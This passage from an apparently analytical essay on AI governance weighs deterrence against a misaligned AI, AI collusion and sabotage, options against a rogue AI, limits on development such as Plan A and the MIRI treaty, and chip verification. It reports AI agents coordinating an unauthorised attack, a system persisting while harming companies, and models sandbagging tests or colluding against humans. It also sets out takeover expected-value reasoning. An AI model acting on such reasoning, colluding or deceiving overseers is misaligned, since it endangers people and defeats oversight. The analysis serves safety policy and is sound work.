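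Even a government that estimates the risk correctly may accept more of it than its neighbours would like. Suppose a new system would bring a country a benefit of 10, while a takeover would cause losses of 500 there and 4,500 in the rest of the world. Building the system is worthwhile for the country if the chance of a takeover is below 2 per cent, but for the world only if it is below 0.2 per cent. The gap disappears if the benefits spread as widely as the losses, as they might with a new medicine. It is likely to be widest for military systems, whose benefits mostly stay within the country.

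Self-interest is therefore a good reason to expect governments to take some precautions, such as better monitoring and an off switch. It is a much weaker reason to expect every government to stop development when the rest of the world would want it to.

### Deterring the system itself

If governments fail to prevent a misaligned system, other countries may still be able to deter it from attacking. The defences against disease and hacking that Buterin proposed might deter it even if they are imperfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position could lose it in a failed attack.

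Let S be the value to the system of keeping its present position, V the value of complete victory and F the value of a failed attack. If an attack would succeed with probability p, attacking has the higher expected value when pV + (1 − p)F is greater than S. If V is 100, F is 0 and S is 60, the chance of success must be above 60 per cent. Good defences in other countries could well keep the chance below that.

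The result changes if the system expects to lose its position anyway. If its developers are about to replace it with a newer model, S might be only 10, so a chance of success above 10 per cent is enough. AI companies replaced their leading models every few months in 2026. Deterrence should work better on a system that has already taken over a defended territory, because nobody is about to replace it and it has more to lose.

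Such a system can also wait. If its capabilities grow faster than other countries' defences, p keeps rising, and the defenders have to hold it below the threshold indefinitely. Kokotajlo thought that once the company and the government trusted a deceptive AI, it would have both more skill and a stronger position than they did. On Buterin's argument, then, defences only delay an attempt, and the length of the delay depends on whether the defenders keep up. The argument also assumes that the system weighs its chances sensibly. Mythos 5 gives some reason to doubt this, because it kept going despite plenty of evidence that it was harming real companies.

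### Collusion and sabotage among the defenders

To keep up, defenders need capable AI of their own, and those systems may be misaligned too. If so, they could build poor defences, as abramdemski pointed out, or join the attacker.

Tom Davidson gave another answer to the sabotage problem, besides comparing the AI's proposals with those of human experts. A system that deliberately does bad research risks being caught, and its developers could then train the behaviour away, perhaps along with the misalignment that caused it. Finnveden thought these checks would have a substantial effect if the whole company took part. Kokotajlo agreed, but expected the company's leaders to trust the system and only a few junior employees to suspect it. Like self-interest, this safeguard works if the people in charge already suspect a problem.

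Finnveden was more worried about collusion. If there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, he expects them to cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Another participant, GideonF, replied that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three AI systems split the future's resources equally, each gets a third, whereas people might offer 80 per cent to a system that helped them defeat the other two. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither check nor enforce such a deal, and that the AI would deliberately make any tools it gave them for checking it defective.

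Davidson considered people better partners than other AI systems. People have courts and a habit of keeping contracts, while AI systems plotting a coup are planning to break the law and lie, so they have little reason to believe one another's promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for the same reason. A single informer can also expose the whole plot. If each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of informing, a plot among five systems has a 59 per cent chance of staying secret, and a plot among twenty has only a 12 per cent chance.

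This calculation is weak because it assumes the systems decide independently. Copies of one model will probably all make the same choice, and even rival companies train their systems with similar methods on similar data. As abramdemski noted, text produced by one AI can end up in another's training data and make the second behave like the first. A plot among twenty such systems may therefore be no more likely to leak than a plot among two.

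Finnveden also thought the conspirators could do without promises by arranging for each of them to keep some power after the takeover. He put the chance that people would offer AI systems a large share of future resources below 50 per cent, even if the offer would prevent a takeover. If one very capable system accused another, he thought, people might be unable to tell which was lying. Davidson replied that some evidence is easy to understand, such as a system being caught trying to copy itself out of its data centre, and that a conspirator that has to avoid leaving such evidence has fewer possible plans. He added that a modest payment might be enough for a system that has little use for vast resources, and a few people could then offer it without all humanity's agreement.

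The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence on whether AI agents will cooperate without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI did not know about the board before the breach. It would therefore be unwise to assume that AI systems cannot find one another. But these agents came from one developer and shared the goal of beating a test. Cooperation between a Chinese system and an American one with different goals would be considerably harder, and defended borders with few connections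 between them would make it harder still.

One trustworthy system might be enough to disrupt a takeover. Davidson argued that takeovers that rely on new factories and machines take years, so an aligned system six months behind could still help in time. He saw this as a reason to have several AI projects instead of one. Kokotajlo would also feel safer with several companies within three months of the leader, but he expected any company that aligned its AI properly to fall more than three months behind.

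### What outsiders could do

Other countries would have few good options after a takeover. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three measures against an AI that has spread around the globe and threatens human survival. Vermeer chose them because the United States could conceivably carry them out worldwide, alone and at short notice.

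The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Even then, some electronics might survive, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding, like many data centres, cuts its strength tenfold. The explosions would also cripple the power grids that people need to survive and fight back, and other nuclear powers might well mistake them for a first strike and retaliate.

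Shutting down the internet would be less violent but hardly easier. One method is to disable the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could store the addresses and carry on. Physically cutting connections would be more thorough. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than a thousand other exchange points, as well as satellites and private networks. At best, a shutdown would slow the AI's spread without removing the AI, since a system that controlled a country could keep running in its own data centres.

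Vermeer thought other AI tools were relatively more likely to work, though they remain speculative. One kind would multiply across infected computers and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and another would find the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too. The hunter's main advantage is that it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen computing power. That advantage shrinks or disappears if the rogue AI has inherited a state's data centres.

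Vermeer did not assess local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, but expected them to do less damage where the targets are known. The home government can easily take such measures if it acts in time, but foreigners would have to attack the defended territory to do so.

Outsiders would first have to work out what had happened. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Outsiders would need to help a government that had lost control of its AI but deter one that had ordered the attack, and a guilty government could blame a rogue AI. There is also no agreed point at which to declare an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies'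 safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for one. Even with clear thresholds, officials who still trusted the system would be unlikely to declare an emergency.

Vermeer concluded that none of the three measures was likely to be reliable. Planning with other countries before a crisis would allow better responses, because local authorities could then act quickly on their own soil. Governments could, for example, agree on how a country that is losing control should call for help and which foreign teams it would let in. Such an agreement would do little for a country whose leaders never noticed the problem. Vermeer's main recommendation was to prevent a rogue AI from emerging.

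## What limits on development would be strict enough

Outsiders can do little once a dangerous system controls a defended territory, so the remaining option is to limit what anyone builds. A limit is strict enough if every new system it allows is one that its makers can control and other countries' defences can withstand. That doesn't necessarily require a complete halt to development.

The earlier model of leads and lags gives a rough estimate of how much development must slow for defences to keep up. With a tenfold defensive margin, a 12-month adaptation lag and a secret programme six months ahead, capability can grow at most tenfold in 18 months. That means doubling no faster than every 5.4 months, compared with the 3.6 that METR measured. If a power station takes ten years to re-equip, the doubling time has to be at least about three years, even if nobody has a lead. Keeping control of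 a system, however, depends more on how capable it is than on how quickly it got there, and nobody knows what level of capability is too high.

### Five things to limit

The most common proposal is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors have something physical to check. A cap does not cover improvements made after training, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A fixed cap also soon becomes too loose, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the operations needed have historically fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, to keep blocking the same systems, a cap would have to fall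 to a third of its original level after one year and to less than half a per cent after five.

A cap on the total stock of chips also limits experiments and the number of copies of a finished model that can run. Governments can enforce it at the few factories that make advanced chips, without knowing what each chip is used for. But developers can still get more out of the chips they have by improving their algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after two years a frozen stock could do work that would take nine times as many chips today. Under a cap, algorithms would probably improve more slowly than that, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

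Limits on compute weaken over time because better algorithms need less of it, and limits on algorithmic research address that cause. A government can forbid certain work, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. It will have more trouble finding a small group that needs little equipment. Nobody can take back an idea once it has spread, so each leak permanently weakens the limits on compute.

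A ban on using AI to do AI research would interrupt the feedback loop that could drive an intelligence explosion. Data centre operators could monitor what people ask models to do and block requests for help building stronger ones. But human researchers could carry on without AI, and operators would have trouble telling AI research from ordinary programming. As capable models become cheaper to run, researchers could also move them to unmonitored computers.

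Finally, governments could limit capability itself by testing finished systems and banning any that exceed a ceiling. Better algorithms would not make the ceiling obsolete, because it applies no matter how a system became capable. But a system can be tested only after it exists, when it may already be dangerous, and a misaligned system might deliberately do badly on the tests. Users can also make a model more capable after testing by giving it better tools.

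Each limit has gaps that another can partly cover, and the two most detailed proposals both combine several.

### A halt that could last decades

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft agreement sets two thresholds for new training runs:

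| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval, monitoring and permitted methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper threshold is low by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the threshold. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars.

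Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and governments would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to monitored chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant devices to show whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one.

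Sixteen H100 chips would take roughly five years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that, so together they would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. But after three years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, 3.7 × 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ do today, and the same 16 chips could perform those in under ten weeks.

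Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed 7.2-fold, about as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress. Approaches other than deep learning might need far less compute still. The agreement would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Medium-sized training runs would have to use approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

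The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that other powers could join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. Meeting these conditions might take decades.

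Scher and colleagues also considered relying on defensive technology, but they expect AI to produce at least one dangerous technology that is too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, they add, attackers may be ahead for a while. The hacking evidence from 2026 supports this second warning, but it can't show whether some future technology will be impossible to defend against.

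The agreement may already be out of date in one respect. It concentrates on training, and a ban on new training would still let companies use existing AI for research. The agreement's designers warned that if AI that could substantially automate AI research already existed, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would be more invasive. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that such AI is close.

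The agreement could be introduced in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. A related proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller first steps. Its drafters doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, wants to slow development instead of stopping it. It introduced its proposal, Plan A, in *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

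Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first send inspectors to the chip factories and tell the chip companies to sell only to licensed customers. They then find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

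In the story, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek train stronger models in these data centres from the early 2030s, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. Everyone in the world can use the results. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts. Millions or even billions of copies of these systems then work on alignment and other problems. Around 2040, if the governments are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give the systems final control over things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, although Alexander would wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advised it.

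A moving ceiling could suit a defended world well, because governments could raise it only as fast as their defences improved. Plan A focuses more on keeping the AI under control. Under the plan, guards search people leaving the data centres, and the network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. With these controls, the plan does not need the expert-level systems to be aligned at first.

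One critic replied that nobody could control millions of brilliant AI agents, however strict the regulation. In the online discussion of the announcement, the AI Futures Project accepted that if control failed at the expert level, the ceiling would have to be lower. Using AI to monitor AI also has a mixed record, as Anthropic's tests on the Mythos 5 break-in showed.

Plan A also requires developers to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, but not their model weights. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, lists the expected benefits as faster safety research, exposure of dangerous practices and easier enforcement. Governments can ban a method once they have seen it, and companies have less reason to invest in algorithms that competitors can copy. But a company might still gain from being first. According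 to one participant in the discussion, one of the plan's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation.

The regulation is also the least developed part. The blogger 1a3orn argued in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor developers but has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In another commenter's hypothetical, an Indian company publishes an incomplete account of a new training technique, and an American regulator with 200 staff takes weeks to respond. By then European and American companies have copied it. Months later there are signs that the technique encourages scheming, and the president has to threaten other leaders to get it withdrawn. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold.

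### Plan S

The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S (for "shutdown"), which halts frontier development. In the discussion, one author called it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. The group chose Plan A because it expects any shutdown deal to break down eventually, and the race would then resume without the alignment research that expert-level AI could have done in the meantime.

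Plan S as written lets chip factories keep expanding. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought this was a mistake, because if a shutdown ended after several decades, far more computing power would be available than exists now. That could leave the world worse off than if there had been no shutdown.

Another participant proposed destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Recovery would take an estimated 10 to 20 years, which would be enough time to negotiate a new deal. China has been trying to build one of these machines since about 2019, had a prototype in 2025 and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028, which suggests that the estimate is reasonable. However, a country that had already built such a machine would recover faster.

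One Plan A author replied that dismantling the supply chain was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from those entitled to inspect it. If everyone else's AI stopped improving, 100,000 hidden chips would give such a project a larger advantage than under Plan A, where legally developed AI keeps improving.

### The overhang

An overhang is unused compute, or known but banned methods, that would allow a sudden jump in capability if a limit failed. Plan A would create both kinds. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compared creating them to stacking dry wood beside a fire.

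Under Plan A, compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) a year from 2030 through 2033, then by about 0.2 orders a year for six years. It grows roughly 100-fold in the first three years (2.1 orders) and roughly 100-fold again in the next seven (1.9 orders), so by 2040 there is about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in compute would speed up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. Compute would have risen 100-fold by 2033, which is two tenfold rises, so if the deal broke down then, the explosion would run 25 times faster. By 2040 compute would have gone through four tenfold rises, and the explosion would run 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

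The result depends heavily on the fivefold estimate:

| Speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3-fold | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 2-fold | 91 days | 23 days |

Some steps also can't go faster with more chips. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay pointed out that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, researchers still have to wait a week. If 30 days of the original year were spent on such waiting, the explosion would take about 43 days in 2033 and 31 in 2040 at Davidson's speeds. The waiting makes a one-day explosion unlikely, but a month is still far too short for defenders who need a year to adapt.

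Banned methods add to the problem because a developer that broke the deal could apply years of published but forbidden algorithms almost at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to try during the 2030s. Each would have some reason to break the deal first if it feared that another was about to.

Whether the overhang makes Plan A a bad idea depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Plan A gives the deal about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening before 2040, according to a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 60 per cent without a deal, 10 per cent if the deal holds and 80 per cent if it breaks. The deal then lowers the overall risk to 45 per cent. But suppose the risk is only 10 per cent without a deal, because a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion anyway, 2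 per cent if the deal holds and 30 per cent if it breaks. The deal then raises the overall risk to 16 per cent. Davidson made the same point without these numbers, and on balance is sympathetic to the plan.

The AI Futures Project proposes to address the overhang with mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), an arrangement in which each side can destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the agreement.

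### Freezing the hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. No stock of chips would build up, so a breakdown would be less sudden.

The drawback is that capability gained from more chips is probably safer than capability gained from better software. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text. Software progress may lead to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Davidson thinks people will eventually have to learn to align such systems, and could use weaker, readable AI to help. New algorithms also reach covert projects more easily than chips do. Developers could reduce this problem by improving security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale or on specialised chips.

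Forethought does not claim to know which approach is safer, but its essay argues for starting with software because that is easier to reverse. Governments can build more data centres later if readable models turn out to be essential. But if they start with hardware and find they can't police it, they have to persuade owners to destroy very valuable property.

A reader replied on Forethought's newsletter that software progress is less predictable and harder to govern. Someone might invent a system that learns continuously from very little data, and the two governments would still have to agree on which research was safe. These objections also apply to Plan A, which needs governments to judge algorithms too, but they are stronger against a plan that relies on algorithms for its progress.

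In the discussion of the announcement, the Plan A team said they preferred progress through compute as part of a reversible deal with MACD, partly because it gives covert projects fewer new ideas to copy. But *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* accepts that a version limiting compute instead of algorithms could answer Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce. One participant in the discussion calls such a version Plan A* and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Algorithms would keep improving, but slowly, because researchers would have few chips for experiments.

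Plan A* avoids the regulator's worst problem, judging research papers, because officials would count chips and factories instead. The case for it seems strong if scarce chips slow research. Cotra's model gives some support to that assumption, but faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a freeze might delay development less than its supporters expect.

### A cheaper way to learn

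Every limit on chips could fail if someone found a much more efficient learning algorithm. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion thought researchers who could communicate freely would probably find one that produced superhuman AI on modest hardware. The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, suggests that such an algorithm is possible. The critic wanted to restrict publication and allow only researchers with security clearance to learn about advanced methods. The United States and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories.

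Lukas Finnveden's earlier worry about AI systems colluding has a parallel with governments. If both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, either could run it in secret, and the deal would survive only if each was too afraid of misalignment to try. Keeping the algorithm secret from thousands of other people would still leave it with the two governments best able to hide a project.

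Plan A treats a discovery like this as unlikely in any given decade. The argument for this, made in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, is that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. People have also thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. This is decent evidence for a ten-year plan but weaker for a longer one. If the chance of such a discovery is 2 per cent a year, it is 18 per cent over ten years and 45 per cent over thirty. Millions of expert-level AI researchers would presumably raise the yearly chance, unless the rules kept them away from the subject.

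### What restraint would cost

The most obvious drawback is that people would have to wait for AI's benefits. Under a halt, patients would have to rely on existing and specialised AI for new cures. People would give up much less under Plan A if its forecasts are right, because expert-level AI would cure many diseases and bring very fast growth during the 2030s. But the stock market might crash when governments announced the plan, since investors could not know whether the pause would end.

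Strict limits are hardest to justify if superintelligence was not coming soon anyway. Mowshowitz, who thinks it is, conceded that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence could not arrive before 2050. He regards timing as his main disagreement with Vitalik Buterin, whose defensive technologies are worth having either way. The policy researcher Séb Krier objected that the plan leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues the opposite. A ceiling that governments can move allows some learning from experience, although a deal between rivals would be slow to change.

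Limits on development could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. They think the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control the first superintelligence. This comparison is convincing if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it, but if it is far off, the agreement would create a danger of abuse while preventing little.

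The proposed institutions fit poorly with the goal of a world without a decisive actor. The MIRI agreement begins with a council of two superpowers that sets limits for everyone. Under Plan A, as Alexander describes it, the other countries are observers without a real vote. Two rivals can check each other, unlike a single ruler, but smaller states would still live under rules they did not make, which is close to what defended territories were supposed to prevent.

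Plan A would also change the balance between the United States and China. By Davidson's figures, the American share of world compute would fall from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 per cent. China would also know all the published algorithms. Davidson fears that if the deal broke down, China could win the race that followed, leading to a single global dictator. An American victory could also produce a ruler nobody could remove, so the concern applies to any winner. Plan A would, however, spread compute more widely, with 45 per cent of it in other countries.

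Limits on research would restrict what scientists can say to one another. Supporters cite long-standing controls on nuclear and chemical weapons research, while a participant in the Plan A discussion recalled that American attempts to restrict cryptography exports failed in the 1990s. AI research is more like cryptography in that people can send it anywhere as text, but testing a frontier method takes expensive equipment. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a system was safe, which is why Plan A calls for publishing research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* summed up the idea as learning what is scary and then not doing it. But published methods also help covert projects, and governments can't make them secret again.

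Ramez Naam argued that Plan A's controls on computing would violate the spirit of American protections for speech and privacy. Mowshowitz replied that free countries had imposed harsher restrictions during wars and the Covid pandemic. Those emergencies ended within a few years, but a limit on AI might have to last for decades.

### How long each limit could hold

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the MIRI agreement's allowance of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. After two and a half years, even a single chip would be too many. If research restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, reaching that point would take more than ten years.

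| Limit | How long it could hold | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute, with free research | Two or three years | Finding chips and agreeing on stronger limits |
| Cap on training compute, with research limits | A decade or more, unless a major discovery leaks | Alignment research and better defences |
| Frozen stock of chips | 15 to 30 years, on one optimistic estimate | Slower progress and a less sudden breakdown |
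| Ban on AI doing AI research | Until capable models run well on unmonitored computers | Preventing an intelligence explosion |
| Capability ceiling | As long as tests are reliable and the agreement lasts | Using expert-level AI to work on alignment |
| Dismantled chip supply | 10 to 20 years after governments abandon the limit | Negotiating a new agreement |

Politics may end a limit before technology does. Alexander notes that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an agreement on AI has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each decade, it has a one in eight chance of lasting three decades. The odds might improve as countries get used to the agreement, or worsen as more of them become able to break it.

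Plan A proposes limits lasting about a decade because it expects agreements to fail, hidden projects to advance and hardware to improve. Alexander adds that the longer people wait for advanced AI, the longer they go without its help against nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Scher and colleagues want the option of several decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. To be secure when the limits ended, a country would also have to use the time to replace the old equipment in its power stations and waterworks, and ten years might be just enough for that.

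## Whether inspectors could find a hidden project

A government that accepts a limit on AI needs to know whether its rivals are obeying it too. In the earlier game between two safe neighbours, with an accident cost of 7, restraint is the better choice only if a state thinks the chance that its neighbour is secretly continuing is below 50 per cent. With an accident cost of 6.2, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. Strong defences make it harder to find out, because outsiders can't go in and look without the host's permission. Without it, they can only use satellites, intercept messages and pay informants.

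Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to check what declared chips are doing, track new chips so that none disappear, and find existing chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to declared chips. They think success depends on finding the undeclared ones, since inspectors would otherwise monitor only what each country chose to show them.

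### What declared chips are doing

Under the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, every declared chip sits in a monitored building. Inspectors have access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras film them, and instruments measure their power use and network traffic. The operator also records the chips' inputs and outputs, and inspectors rerun a random sample of these computations. If the operator was training a model while claiming to answer users' questions, the results won't match the records.

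Suppose inspectors repeat one computation in a thousand. An operator that falsifies a single computation will almost certainly go undetected, but one that falsifies 3,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of doing so. Training a large model takes far more than 3,000 computations, so light checking may be enough. But inspectors might learn trade secrets or read users' private conversations. Cryptographic proofs could confirm a computation without revealing its contents, but producing them still takes an enormous amount of computing.

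A cheaper method is to connect the chips with slow cables. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It* explains that training requires much faster connections than running a finished model, at least with the algorithms of 2025. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 28 hours, while ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds. However, researchers are developing methods that need fewer exchanges, so the permitted speed might have to fall over time.

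If inspectors still can't tell what a data centre is being used for, the operator can cut its power while they watch. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect checking data centres to remain feasible even if the limits become much stricter.

### Keeping known chips from disappearing

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre.

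A chip could also help prove where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

A country might try to evade inspectors by building a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider that infeasible today because such factories are too large and complex. If dangerous AI someday needed much less compute, a smaller factory might be enough, but they expect it would still be easier to find than the data centres using its chips.

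Chips have already disappeared in large numbers under weaker controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a 90 per cent interval) into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

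Epoch AI combined two methods. The first began with indictments and news reports, which alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through an intermediary. Epoch AI allowed for false allegations and assumed that about a quarter of all diversion had become public. For the second method, it multiplied the number of dealers on China's grey market by the amount each might sell.

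The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both rely on guesses about what investigators missed. The American think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000.

Nobody was tracking each of these chips from the factory, and China does not forbid their sale. A proper registry would probably reduce such losses, but it would not help with chips that had already disappeared.

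### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't necessarily reveal where they are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of them.

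Data centres are easiest to recognise by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, and nearly all of that becomes heat. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but the building needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

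Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. This number comes from a single study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A government could try to hide a site by disguising the cooling equipment or putting the chips inside a large factory. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They call this one of the least certain parts of their analysis, and much of the relevant knowledge is probably secret. The think tank IFP has recommended that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation.

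A project would be harder to hide on ordinary phones and computers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could use that many in secret. The largest successful training run across separate sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

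### Searching through the power grid

A project could avoid detection by satellites by dividing its AI chips among many small sites. Each site, or island, would train its own copy of the model and periodically exchange updates with the others. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity use would reveal islands in the United States as small as 16 H100 chips, the most that the MIRI agreement allows anyone to keep outside a monitored facility.

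Such an island uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, about as much as 20 American households. That load would be obvious on a household meter. It would usually be obvious on a separate business meter too, because most businesses use much less power at night. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility, for example, gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, to help find cannabis growers.

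An island is harder to find if it draws its power through a larger business's meter. Parshall assumes it could go unnoticed if the business uses at least five times as much power as the island, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 islands to finish within two years. If inspectors can't tell from the meters which businesses are hiding an island, they have to visit businesses at random.

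The inspectors need to find only one island to expose the project. Suppose k of N candidate sites hide an island, and inspectors visit n sites. Each island escapes detection with probability 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with probability about (1 − n/N)^k, or roughly e^(−kn/N). That probability falls to 5 per cent when kn/N is about 3, so inspectors need about 3N/k visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one island. For 130 islands among 235,000 sites, that is about 5,400 visits.

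Parshall's figure is 2,649 visits a year. The exact formula gives about 5,300 visits in total. Parshall spreads them over two years because, even under strict limits, a longer training run would fall behind one started later with better chips and algorithms.

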